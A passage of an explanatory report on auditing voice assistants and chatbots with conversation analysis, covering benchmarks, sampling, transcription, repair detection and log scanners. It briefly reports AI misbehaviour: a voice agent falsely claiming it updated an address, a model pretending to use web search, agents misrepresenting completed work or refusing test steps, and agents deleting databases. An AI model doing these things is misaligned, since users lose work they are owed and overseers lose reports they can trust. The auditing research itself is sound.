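For τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed conversations. They traced 77 of the failures to the agent and 14 to the simulated caller. The pass rate doesn't show this split. They found that agents often failed to take down a name or email address even when the caller spelled it out, which blocked everything that followed. In one conversation, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had not.

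Two measures can rank the same systems differently, and the scores don't show why. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks voice agents by users' preferences and also reports how often they complete their tasks. A version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranks first for preference but completes 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 ranks ninth and completes 94.7%. To learn why people prefer an agent that completes fewer tasks, someone would have to listen to the conversations or ask the users.

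### Which troubles can become test items

Testers can readily turn a trouble into a test item if they can write or record the user's side in advance. Examples include a pause halfway through a request, an "mm-hmm" during an answer, a wake word at the end of a sentence, and a correction that depends on one stressed syllable, such as "fifTY". *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tests four commercial voice systems on tasks where delivery matters as well as words. *Instruct-FD* (2026) tests whether voice systems follow instructions about turn-taking, which would cover Cédric telling ChatGPT to wait. Lachenmaier and colleagues' questions about maths answers already test repair in written chats.

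Testing for some problems requires a simulated user who responds to the system. The Kents' failed quiz requests could become a test item in which the simulated user knows only what the device has said. The score would be the number of attempts the user needs to find a request that works. The copier's feeder could become a similar item, with a user who believes that the machine copies one page at a time. A designer who assumed that people read every instruction, or that they stop trying after a refusal, would not have thought of either item.

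Turning a conversational problem into a test item can also remove the evidence that it was a problem. In one τ-Voice conversation, the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent breaks off and replies, "Sure, take your time." The benchmark counts this as an error whatever the caller does next, although a real caller might have found the reply polite.

Accommodation work is much harder to test for. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini by playing it one side of a recorded conversation, and a recorded speaker can't adapt to the machine as Emma did. τ-Voice's simulated caller does respond to the agent, but it reads the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the caller has a perfect memory and is more patient than a real one. A designer could program a simulated caller to give up or go quiet, but would need recordings of real users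 to know when people do that.

Other problems depend on who is present and what they can reasonably expect from each other. Whether the Echo should have resumed the music for the Kents' daughter depends on who decides such things in that family. If the car had made its 11-second stop at a red light instead of at the kerb, it would not have looked like an offer to yield. The airport robot caused trouble by driving between a couple and their bags, but it could have driven between two abandoned suitcases without bothering anyone.

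A tester could simulate any of these scenes after reading a description. The system might then learn to handle that scene, but passing the test would be weak evidence that it could handle a different family, street or airport. To find problems like these, the auditor needs new recordings from the place where the system will be used.

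## What the method cannot show

New recordings would share many of the limits that existing ones have. The best guide to those limits is a review by Mlynář and colleagues, who looked for every study in English, German or French that used EMCA to analyse recordings of people dealing with AI. They last searched on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found 53 studies published between 1994 and 2022.

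### The evidence up to 2022

Twenty-seven of the studies examined robots. Another 13 examined voice systems, including telephone lines, and nine examined virtual agents, which are animated figures on a screen. Only two were about self-driving vehicles and two about chatbots. The table shows how the researchers obtained their recordings.

| Source of the recordings | All | Robots | Voice systems | Virtual agents | Chatbots | Vehicles |
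|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic: the interaction would have happened without the researchers | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Researchers recruited people or installed the machine, but outside a laboratory | 23 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Experimental | 20 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The rows add up to 54 because one robot study used two kinds of recording. Both chatbot studies were experiments, so the review covers no recordings of people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

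Counting studies also overstates the amount of evidence, because five of the nine studies of virtual agents used recordings of the same agent, a cartoon-like figure called Max on a screen in a shopping centre. As is usual in this kind of review, Mlynář and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. They also left out books, including Suchman's.

By the reviewers' main count, a hidden person operated the machine in 11 studies for at least part of the research. The reviewers included them because the participants could not tell there was no AI. An auditor can learn from these studies how people treat a machine they believe is working by itself, but not how a real system fails.

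Since the search ended, conversation analysts have turned to language models. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026) uses video to examine how people fit ChatGPT into the timing of their activities. *Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence* (Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues, 2025) compares how 75 university students in Japan performed English role-plays with human tutors and with a language-model agent. *Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence* (Waring and Lee, 2026) reviews the findings and methods of such studies. But role-plays are tasks set by researchers, so studies of newer systems don't necessarily use naturalistic recordings.

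### What fifty recordings can establish

Conversation analysts answer the complaint that close analysis gives no failure rates by arguing that a single clear case can help explain how a kind of trouble arises. Mlynář and colleagues accept that the tradition tends to avoid universal generalisations. They consider this useful in fields dominated by theory and experiments, because the evidence comes from real settings and from how the participants themselves understood events.

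An auditor needs to know which failures a small collection of recordings is likely to miss. If a failure occurs independently in a proportion p of uses, the chance that n randomly chosen recordings, each of one use, contain at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of at least one case in 50 recordings | Recordings needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
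| 0.1% of uses | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 1% of uses | 39.5% | 299 |
| 5% of uses | 92.3% | 59 |

An auditor with 50 recordings would probably miss a failure that affects one use in a hundred. On a service with a million uses a day, that failure would happen 10,000 times a day.

If the auditor finds no cases in 50 recordings, that rules out only fairly high rates. At a true rate of 5.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5.8%, but can't exclude 5% or 1%. Finding one case would also leave the rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

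These figures are too high if the recordings come from only a few homes. Suppose a device never understands a particular accent, and one household in 20 speaks with that accent. Fifty recordings from five households would then be no better than five recordings, and the chance of including an affected household would be 23%, rather than the 92% in the table. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If half the failures are invisible to the auditor, the chance of finding one that occurs in 5% of uses falls from 92% to 72%.

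A recording often contains many uses, which is a good reason to count requests as well as recordings. The five households with an Echo made 883 requests, so if 1% of requests failed in a particular way, one would expect about nine cases. However, all nine might come from the same home.

The size of a collection matters for explanation too. The call that made Schegloff revise the rule about who speaks first was one of roughly 500. A random sample of 50 would have had only about a 10% chance of including it.

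### Who chose the recordings

This research rarely uses randomly selected recordings. The enthusiasts who filmed self-driving cars for YouTube may have left out uneventful journeys, which would make trouble look too common, or embarrassing ones, which would make it look too rare. A viewer can't tell which effect was larger.

Lenny, a voice chatbot in the review, shows how the choice of recordings can distort a result. It keeps telemarketers on the line by playing pre-recorded phrases whenever they stop talking. Sahin and colleagues (2017), whose work Mlynář and colleagues summarise, reported an average call length of just under ten minutes. But the recordings came from YouTube, where people have more reason to post a long, funny call than one in which the telemarketer hung up immediately.

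The selection affects the explanation of how Lenny works much less. Lenny first sounds willing to talk, and then seems to have trouble hearing and speaking, which takes the caller time to resolve. Anyone can check this against the transcript of a long call. An auditor who also wants to know how often Lenny succeeds should first draw a random sample from all the calls, and then choose some for close analysis. The published report should state how many recordings the auditor examined and how many of them contained the problem.

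### Cameras and researchers in the room

People may behave differently when they know that someone is recording them. In eight of the 53 studies, a researcher also took part in the interaction. In Pelikan's recording of Ulrich and the toy robot Cozmo, for example, the robot failed to answer Ulrich, and the researcher suggested that it learn everyone's names. When Ulrich introduced himself too early, the researcher explained that the robot couldn't do it that fast and needed some help. Without the researcher, the guests might have put the toy away before the misunderstanding about beer happened.

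Analysts account for the effects of being observed by transcribing what the researcher does along with everything else and looking for signs that people are reacting to the camera. Rudaz and colleagues apply the same principle to all outside influences. They consider factors such as age and attitudes to technology only when these show in what people do.

Close analysis of a recording can pick up a glance at the camera or a joke about being filmed, but it can't reveal what people decided not to do. Someone who would normally swear at a smart speaker, or ask it about an embarrassing illness, may keep quiet while being recorded. People don't always hold back. One user, Annabelle, called her Echo "utterly useless" with a camera in the room. An auditor could test for the effect by comparing the device's logs from weeks with and without the recorder. A sudden drop in requests, or in certain kinds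 of request, would suggest that the recorder had changed how people used the device.

### Consent and privacy

The people whose interactions with AI most need auditing are sometimes the hardest to record ethically. Ten of the studies in the review involved adults and children together, and seven involved people with cognitive impairments such as dementia. Some of these people would need help to decide whether to take part, or someone else to decide for them.

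It is also difficult to get consent from everyone who is recorded. The recorder in the Echo study could capture visitors who never spoke to the device and didn't know they were being recorded. At the airport, researchers could ask the cleaners for permission, but it was impractical to ask every passenger who walked past a 360-degree camera. With Lenny, asking the telemarketer for consent at the start of the call would have revealed the trick.

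Researchers can reduce the intrusion by letting people stop the recording and delete parts of it, as Annabelle could, and by replacing names, as Pelikan did. But a false name in a transcript doesn't disguise a voice or a face in the recording. If a team protects people by publishing only the transcript, readers can challenge the team's interpretation but can't check the transcript's accuracy. The Echo study showed that two published transcripts of one recording can give different lengths for the same silence. An auditor could let an independent reviewer see the original recordings under a confidentiality agreement.

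Privacy also affects which failures an auditor finds. Households that refuse to take part, or switch off the recorder during arguments and medical conversations, may encounter different failures from those that leave it on.

### Causes inside the system

A recording shows how people responded to a failure, and their response can point to the wrong cause. Mlynář and colleagues note that in several studies users treated trouble as a hearing problem, although the system had not indicated what was wrong. A user may repeat a request more loudly when the system recognized every word but misinterpreted the request.

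Analysts working from recordings can't inspect the software, but they argue that users are in the same situation. Someone trying to start a quiz has to act on what the machine shows them. This argument is sound for a study of users, but an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know more.

It is also unsettled how much analysts should know about the technology. Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether analysts should be guided only by what participants understand, and whether technical knowledge changes what analysts see. One option Reeves describes is for analysts to learn technical skills and study the work of building AI from the inside. In an audit, pairing an analyst with an engineer who can read the system's internal records would probably be quicker.

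### Findings that go out of date

Software can change before a study of it appears. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's advanced voice mode about nine months after Rudaz and colleagues published their analysis of it. More than 14 months passed between the last search for Mlynář and colleagues' review and its acceptance by a journal.

Stokoe, Albert and Pearl (2026), in *What is “conversational” about conversational technologies, products, and services?*, give an example of how the trouble itself can change. In a recorded call to a holiday company, a customer describes herself as "a lady of a certain age" to explain why she is phoning instead of using the website. The salesperson laughs and lets her continue, and she then says that she is trying to make a booking. Stokoe and colleagues tried this kind of opening on three automated systems:

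| System | Response to the customer's explanation |
|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot | Did not understand, and told the customer to start another chat or phone the bank |
| A later version of the chatbot | Did not understand, and asked the customer to type another message |
| An OpenAI language model | Understood, but sympathised and reassured her at length before asking where and when she wanted to travel |

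An auditor who had tested only the bank's chatbot would warn about a misunderstanding that the language model avoided, and would miss its long-windedness.

Stokoe and colleagues argue that the basic organisation of conversation, including turn-taking and repair, stays the same while products change. If so, an auditor can keep using what analysts have learned about people. Reeves's experience gives this some support, since much of what Reeves and colleagues had to say about voice assistants felt like a repeat of earlier arguments by Suchman and others. But even if findings about how people repair misunderstandings last, an auditor can't use them to determine whether the current model still causes a particular misunderstanding.

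### How far analysts agree

Few people have the training to do this work. EMCAI, a network for researchers who combine EMCA with the study of AI, began in 2020 with about 30 regular participants. Its membership suggests that companies could not quickly hire many analysts, though the network doesn't include everyone who is qualified.

Conversation analysts also rarely report how often two analysts working separately reach the same conclusion. Data sessions and published transcripts can expose a weak interpretation, but once analysts have discussed a recording together, nobody can measure how far they would have agreed on their own.

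Experienced analysts can disagree even about a single word. Lynch's *Whose tent are we in?* criticises a 2016 article in which John Heritage and Chase Raymond used 102 apologies from recorded phone calls to test whether people apologise more elaborately for greater offences. In one call, Les twice says "Sorry?" after failing to hear something, and the other speaker repeats what was said. Heritage and Raymond treated this "Sorry?" as a minimal apology that accepts responsibility for the problem, but Lynch doubts that it is an apology.

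Another critic, Rieger, had objected that a "sorry" probably isn't an apology if nobody responds to it as one. This is close to an argument from next-turn proof. Heritage and colleagues answered with Goffman's idea that people who apologise often have in mind the worst way others could interpret what they did. Everyone involved could read the same transcripts, so more detail would not necessarily have settled the disagreement.

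An auditor should have two analysts mark the same recordings before they discuss them. Suppose each marks 10 of 100 exchanges as failures, but only five exchanges are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90% of the exchanges. But two people who each marked 10% of the exchanges at random would agree on about 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysts would need clearer criteria before anyone relied on their count.

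### Should analysts evaluate technology at all?

Many in the tradition would object to auditing at all. Garfinkel and Sacks recommended "ethnomethodological indifference", which gives professional sociology's methods no privilege over anyone else's. Lynch explains this attitude with an analogy from Wes Sharrock and Bob Anderson. They compare a conventional sociologist to a drama critic who judges a play from the audience, and an ethnomethodologist to someone who describes how the company puts the play on, without suggesting improvements.

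Stokoe and colleagues extend this to language models by comparing conversations to pebbles on a beach. Geologists can explain how pebbles differ, but no pebble is good or bad. They discuss a technology founder's list of reasons why language models get "lost" in long conversations, such as making premature assumptions and giving wordy answers. They then show people doing similar things in a sales call and in a customer's call to a window company. These calls might be unpleasant or inefficient, but they are still conversations.

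Yet the same paper concludes that turn-taking, repair and other basic features of interaction provide criteria for evaluating anything described as conversational. Stokoe and Albert, who co-wrote it and are among the analysts who warn against grading conversations, also helped devise a test for AI. *The conversational action test* (Albert, Housley and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a new way to evaluate conversational systems.

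Resemblance to human conversation is not always the right standard. Mlynář and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues of a virtual agent that asked every patient at a memory clinic a fixed series of questions in the same way. This made the agent less like a doctor, but it could also make patients' answers easier to compare. An auditor who marked the agent down for failing to adapt its questions could encourage a change that made it less effective.

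The method also faces a political objection. Reeves warns that technologists have more money than the analysts who work with them, so the technologists' priorities can easily determine what gets studied. The analysts may end up offering design tips and censoring findings that don't lead to any. Reeves and Porcheron (2022) argue in *Conversational AI* that designers need to understand how people control and manage these systems in everyday life more than they need to make the systems better "participants". An analyst hired to make Alexa more conversational might overlook how Susan, at the Kents' dinner table, tried to stop her daughter from using it.

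These objections don't rule out an audit, but they affect how to organise one. The analyst can describe what users had to do to get a result, and someone else can decide whether that was acceptable and defend the standard used. Brown and colleagues described what users had to do at the airport but declined to judge whether it was acceptable. Reeves's concern is also a reason not to let the company that built the system choose the recordings or veto the findings.

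### The charge of drift

Researchers in the tradition also disagree about whether conversation analysis has drifted away from ethnomethodology. In *Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis and Constructive Analysis*, Button, Lynch and Sharrock (2022) argue that researchers have brought back the "constructive analysis" that Garfinkel and Sacks opposed, and that the field needs a "re-boot".

Constructive analysis sorts expressions into fixed categories, even though their meaning depends on the situation. A car horn, for example, can be a warning, a greeting or an objection. A researcher who collects recordings of horns, labels them all "warnings" and calculates how often drivers obey them gets a result that depends partly on the label. Lynch considers the study of apologies a clear case, because it put "Sorry?" said on a bad telephone line in the same collection as real expressions of regret.

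Maynard and Clayman (2018), in *Mandarin ethnomethodology or mutual interchange?*, reject an earlier round of this criticism. They point out that Sacks was already comparing collections of similar cases in lectures from 1964, looking for patterns that held across situations. They see ethnomethodology and conversation analysis as compatible, and accuse their critics of never properly defining the "radical" character that conversation analysis has supposedly lost.

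Most of the AI studies that Mlynář and colleagues reviewed use the concepts of conversation analysis, and the reviewers acknowledge that their selection rules left out much of the more radical work. In one excluded study, Philippe Sormani assembled a "do-it-yourself AI" kit by following its instructions and ran into problems that the marketing had not mentioned. An auditor could easily do the same with a product, setting it up as a customer would, without recording anyone else.

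An auditor who counts failures has to side partly with Maynard and Clayman, because any count treats events from different occasions as the same kind of thing. But Lynch's criticism is a good reason to publish the cases behind the count, so that readers can see whether a user who said "sorry?" was apologising or had not heard.

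## Applying the method to millions of conversations

Conversation analysts can spend a whole meeting on a few seconds of talk, so applying the method to a service with millions of users would require software to do some of the work. For speech, the software would first have to produce a transcript with the timings, overlaps and short responses that analysts rely on. It would then have to identify what people were doing in their turns, such as starting a repair, and what they were doing with their eyes and hands if there is video. Written chats need no transcription, so they are the easiest place to start.

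### Transcribing speech

Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *The timing bottleneck*, tested five widely used speech recognisers on an hour of conversation in each of six languages. People began about half of their turns in slight overlap with the previous speaker. None of the recognisers represented any overlap, so they lost up to 15% of the speech. They were especially likely to omit short responses such as "mhm", "oh" and "huh?".

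These losses carried over into later steps. Liesenfeld and colleagues ran a simple program for labelling turns on human and automatic transcripts of the same English talk. The number of times it used each common label differed between the two by 28% to 47% on average, depending on the recogniser. The program identified one speaker's "pardon?" as a repair when it worked from one recogniser's transcript, but missed it in the transcripts from two others, which had merged the word into the other person's turn.

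Newer systems do represent overlapping speech, but often wrongly. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on nearly 33 hours of meetings, dinner parties, podcasts and other recordings, mostly in Chinese and English. The best had a word error rate of 22.5%, meaning 22.5 wrong, missing or extra words for every 100 spoken. Word-recognition error rates were 27 to 39 percentage points higher when other people talked over at least half of an utterance than when there was no overlap. The systems credited only 31% to 63% of overlapped speech to the right speaker.

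They also located between 40% and 85% of the points where overlaps began or ended, to within half a second. That tolerance is wide for conversation analysis, since the assistant's entire delay in the invented exchange about the timer was 0.6 seconds.

Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, found that overlapping segments made up 32% of one set of office meetings but accounted for about 90% of the errors. VibeVoice, a transcription system built on a language model, often wrote down only the dominant speaker and left out short responses that someone else had talked over. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced, had an error rate of 39% on these meetings when timing didn't matter. The rate rose to 126% when words more than five seconds out of place counted as errors. (It can exceed 100% because extra words count too.)

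Better recordings reduce transcription errors. In the same study, the best system using several microphones had an error rate of 15.0% on the office meetings, compared with 24.6% for the best system using one. *Time is On My Side* (2025) used 1,594 video chats with a separate audio file for each speaker to compare automatic transcripts with software that detects speech. The transcripts typically covered 81% of the speech that the software detected. An auditor of a voice assistant has an advantage, because the company should have a clean copy of everything the assistant said and can subtract it from the recording.

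Dictation programs offer settings that deliberately remove fillers, repeated words and self-corrections, which are evidence an auditor could use. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that one such setting cut Gemini's error rate from 6.9% to 3.9% when transcripts were compared with the message the user meant to write. The same setting did slightly worse when they were compared with what the user had actually said, though the difference was small enough to be chance. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) concludes that this kind of cleaning makes it harder to classify what speakers are doing. An auditor should therefore choose a verbatim setting, even if the cleaned version scores better.

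Correcting automatic transcripts by hand doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?* (2026), 11 people transcribed the same Italian recordings with and without automatic drafts. The drafts could make them faster but did not consistently make them more accurate. A sensible approach would be to use automatic transcripts to find stretches worth examining, then have an analyst transcribe those stretches from the audio.

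### The argument about counting

Even with a perfect transcript, researchers must decide what to count. Schegloff warned in *Reflections on Quantification in the Study of Conversation* (1993) that researchers often count before they understand what they are counting. One of his examples was measuring sociability by laughs per minute. People laugh at particular points, typically in response to something laughable, so the number of laughs means little without the number of places where laughter would have been relevant. The absence of a laugh also means something different after a joke than it does while someone is giving directions.

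The same problem affects a count of repairs. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. If chatbot users start repairs much less often, the chatbot may be clearer than a person, or its users may have stopped trying to fix misunderstandings. The paper also cites an experiment in which people started fewer repairs when they conversed through a text interface, and fewer still when they knew that a machine had generated the words. A low count in a chat log is therefore weak evidence that the chats went well.

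In *Coding Social Interaction* (2015), Tanya Stivers, also a conversation analyst, defended coding, which means sorting cases into fixed categories. Stivers accepted that coding discards detail, but argued that it is compatible with conversation analysis if the categories come from close study of cases. Such coding lets researchers answer questions they can't answer from single cases, such as whether a practice is more common in some groups than others.

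Auditors need such comparisons, so they have to follow Stivers. They can still meet Schegloff's objection by counting opportunities as well as events. If an assistant ignores users' corrections, for example, auditors should report what share of attempted corrections it ignored. Otherwise, a version of the assistant that users had given up correcting would appear to have improved.

### Testing software that looks for repair

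Repair is a good test of automatic coding because analysts have studied it for 50 years. *"Mm, Wat?" Detecting Other-initiated Repair Requests in Dialogue* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier trained to find the turns in which listeners start a repair. The data were recordings of pairs of Dutch speakers describing odd shapes to each other. The classifier scored 94.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged).

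That test contained roughly equal numbers of repairs and ordinary stretches of talk. In real conversation, ordinary talk is far more common, so a classifier has many more chances to raise a false alarm. The team later tested the same approach on the Dutch recordings with repairs and ordinary talk in their natural proportions, and its score fell to 69.2. They also divided the data differently, so the change in proportions may not explain the whole drop.

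The later study, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?*, also used French video calls and compared three methods:

| Method | F1, French video calls | F1, Dutch shape-describing task |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model without special training | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| Classifier trained on words and sound | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Classifier trained on words, sound and video | 71.1 | 79.6 |

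The general-purpose model was a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, so its scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. The French results are also unstable because seven hours of calls contained only 47 repairs, compared with 378 in eight hours from the Dutch pairs.

A third study by the same group, *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026), had language models label repairs in these two collections, using prompts that guided them through the reasoning step by step. The models agreed only weakly with human annotators, particularly about whether someone was signalling trouble. They relied more on typical wording than on context, and gave plausible but misleading explanations. An auditor therefore can't check a label just by reading the model's explanation.

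Models do better at some related tasks. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT labelled the functions of turns in casual conversation about as well as people did. All these tests predate the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at repair too. The drop from 94.6 to 69.2 is still a good reason for an auditor to test any model on conversations in their natural proportions.

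### Reading video

Video improved the scores in the repair study. Face- and body-tracking software measured features that conversation analysts had already linked to repair, such as raised or furrowed eyebrows, a forward lean and a sudden stillness. The trained classifier learned from those measurements, without a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to interpret the scenes. This division of labour is useful because analysts decide what might matter and software measures it on every frame.

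General-purpose models have trouble with such detail. Ngo and colleagues cite a test in which models reliably labelled broad categories of posture but did worse on subtle differences in behaviour.

Bu and Ju (2024), in *ReStory*, tried a vision-language model on footage of rubbish bins that researchers drove around a public square by remote control. The model wrote captions for frames from the footage. Software then matched the captions to those of an existing storyboard, the series of stills that analysts use to show how an encounter unfolded, and assembled a new storyboard featuring a different person. Its purpose was to create plausible new scenes for designers, so it doesn't test whether a model can code a recording. But its errors are relevant to anyone who wants to try:

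- The software ignored distance. An arm holding out rubbish can look like a throw from close up and like an invitation to the robot from further away.
- It could put events in the wrong order. In one of six new storyboards, the researchers had to swap two frames.
- The model sometimes described things that weren't in the picture.

The team sampled two frames a second, which was enough for storyboards. That rate would be too slow for much of what analysts look at, since people may shift their gaze towards a speaker only about 0.7 seconds before they start a repair.

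### How AI evaluators read logs

Organisations that test AI agents already analyse large numbers of written records. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a procedure based on practice at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the logs in a searchable database.
3. Read some of them.
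4. Turn the general question into a specific one, with signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, a program or a prompted language model that looks for those signs.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

In their example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read the logs and noticed that some agents were refusing steps they described as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then wrote instructions for a language model, defining four categories from no refusal to complete refusal.

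On 400 samples, this scanner matched the human refusal labels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. But only one researcher supplied those labels, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. The check also led the team to change the definition of refusal to cover agents that gave up and blamed the task. They then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set, which can make a scanner look better than it would on new logs.

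For more subjective categories, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who can't see the scanner's answers. They also advise checking samples that the scanner did not flag, and requiring it to cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that are clearly not in the log. Conversation analysts also expect each other to cite the relevant lines.

They would be warier of the suggestion to break long logs into pieces, or to read about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. This saves time but can leave out the cause of a problem. In Suchman's garden path example, the users made their mistake several steps before anything looked wrong.

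Two tools are common in this work. Inspect Scout, which the guide uses for its examples, is an open-source library for searching logs and for building and checking scanners. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps researchers search and summarise large collections of agent transcripts. According to the guide, Docent's developers found that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the agents that they were being tested.

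How accurate a scanner must be depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete a database. Such events are rare, so people can check every alarm by hand, and the scanner should above all avoid missing a deletion. An auditor who wants to know how often something happens has to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

### Public chats as a stand-in for private ones

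Most of the conversations an auditor would want to scan are private, so it matters whether public ones give similar results. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this with WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations whose failures Potts and Sudhof labelled. They took about 100,000 of its conversations and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking then judged the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty. The researchers compared how often each behaviour appeared with estimates from at least 200,000 private conversations per model.

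For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. If the rate predicted from WildChat was one in 1,000 conversations, an error of that size would put the real rate at about one in 330 or one in 3,000. Some predictions were much worse, since the range containing 95% of them extended to a factor of 11. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but too rough to show that a new version has halved the rate of a problem.

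The method also detected a habit peculiar to GPT-5.1 Thinking, which was pretending to use web search as a calculator. The model did this about as often on WildChat as in real use. The prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. WildChat contains few agent tasks.

The same judging system produced both sets of rates, so their agreement doesn't show that its judgements were right. As in Potts and Sudhof's re-run with newer models, no user saw the new replies, so an audit can't use this method to learn how users would react to them.

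### A two-stage procedure

An auditor could have analysts decide what to look for through close analysis, then use software to estimate how often it happens.

In the first stage, analysts work through a few dozen recordings or chats until they find a problem that seems worth counting. They collect more cases, including ones that are hard to classify, and write a definition with examples of what does and doesn't qualify. Two analysts then apply the definition separately to the same conversations and revise it if they disagree too often. In the second stage, software applies the definition to the whole collection, and people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

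The following numbers are invented. Analysts have noticed that a chatbot sometimes repeats a misunderstanding immediately after the user has corrected it. Software searches a million conversations and flags 45,400 of them, a raw rate of 4.54%. Tests on conversations that people had labelled show that the software flags 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The auditor can then correct the raw rate:

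True rate = (raw rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

= (4.54% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%) = 2%

| | Conversations | With the trouble | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45,400 | 16,000 | 29,400 |
| Not flagged | 954,600 | 4,000 | 950,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 980,000 |

The raw rate was more than twice the true rate. The software wrongly flagged only 3% of the conversations without the problem, but there were so many of these conversations that almost two-thirds of all flags were false alarms.

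When the trouble is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. The same calculation would give a true rate of 3.3% if the false-positive rate were 2%, and 0.7% if it were 4%. Even a test on 1,000 trouble-free conversations would leave the false-positive rate uncertain by about one percentage point either way.

Checking the software's results on the collection itself is safer. Suppose people read 500 of the flagged conversations and find that 176 (35.2%) are real cases. They also read 2,000 of the unflagged conversations and find eight real cases (0.4%) that the software missed. The estimated share of real cases in the collection is then 4.54% × 35.2% + 95.46% × 0.4%, or 1.98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.4%.

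If people had read 2,500 random conversations without any software, they would have found about 50 cases, with an interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.6%. The software makes the estimate somewhat more precise for the same amount of reading. More importantly, it provides 184 confirmed cases instead of 50, which analysts can take back to the first stage to check whether they have treated two different kinds of trouble as one.

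The auditor should then divide by the number of conversations in which the failure could have occurred. If users tried to correct the chatbot in 100,000 of the million conversations, it repeated the misunderstanding in 20% of those, a much more serious finding than 2% of all conversations. As with recordings from only a few homes, the intervals are too narrow if a few heavy users account for many of the conversations. In that case, the auditor should sample users first and then conversations.

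This arithmetic cannot recover trouble that leaves no trace in the records, and the people checking the samples still have to look up the facts to find false answers that users accepted.

### Who can get the records

AI companies are best placed to carry out the second stage because they hold the conversations. They can also choose which troubles to count and which results to publish. To protect users' privacy, Sheahan and Carroll released only overall rates and comparisons, so outsiders can't check the private half of their study.

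Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that outside evaluators generally can't see such data, and suggest that companies validate public collections against their own records. Outsiders also normally can't see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers withheld it from their judge, the average prediction error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions about concealed uncertainty became much worse.

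A company could also run an outside auditor's scanner on its own systems and return the counts. The auditor would still need to read samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, since the correction depends on them. An agreement could let the auditor read them on the company's premises, with names and other identifying details removed.

Users can also donate their conversations, as WildChat's users did. But donors choose to take part, and they may hold back as people do when they know they are being recorded. The households that let researchers examine their Echo logs made a similar donation on a smaller scale. Barthel and colleagues found many commands missing from such a log, so donors of voice data would also need to record at least a sample of their conversations themselves.

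## Using the findings to train and design AI systems

Developers can use what they learn from recordings to write a rule into the product, add an item to a test, label examples for a model to learn from, or reward a model according to how users react. The table shows how each might apply to Emma, whose "yes" kept interrupting ChatGPT as it read to her.

| Route | How it works | Emma's case |
|---|---|---|
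| Design rule | Developers specify the behaviour in code or in the model's instructions | Keep reading after a short acknowledgement |
| Test item | Developers measure the behaviour and compare versions | Play "yes" during an answer and count how often the system stops |
| Labelled examples | People mark cases in recordings, and developers fine-tune a model on them, which means training it further | Mark each "yes" as "go on" or as an attempt to take over |
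| Reward from reactions | Software scores what users do after a reply, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common | Lower the score if the user has to ask for the article again |

### Design rules in a shopping mall

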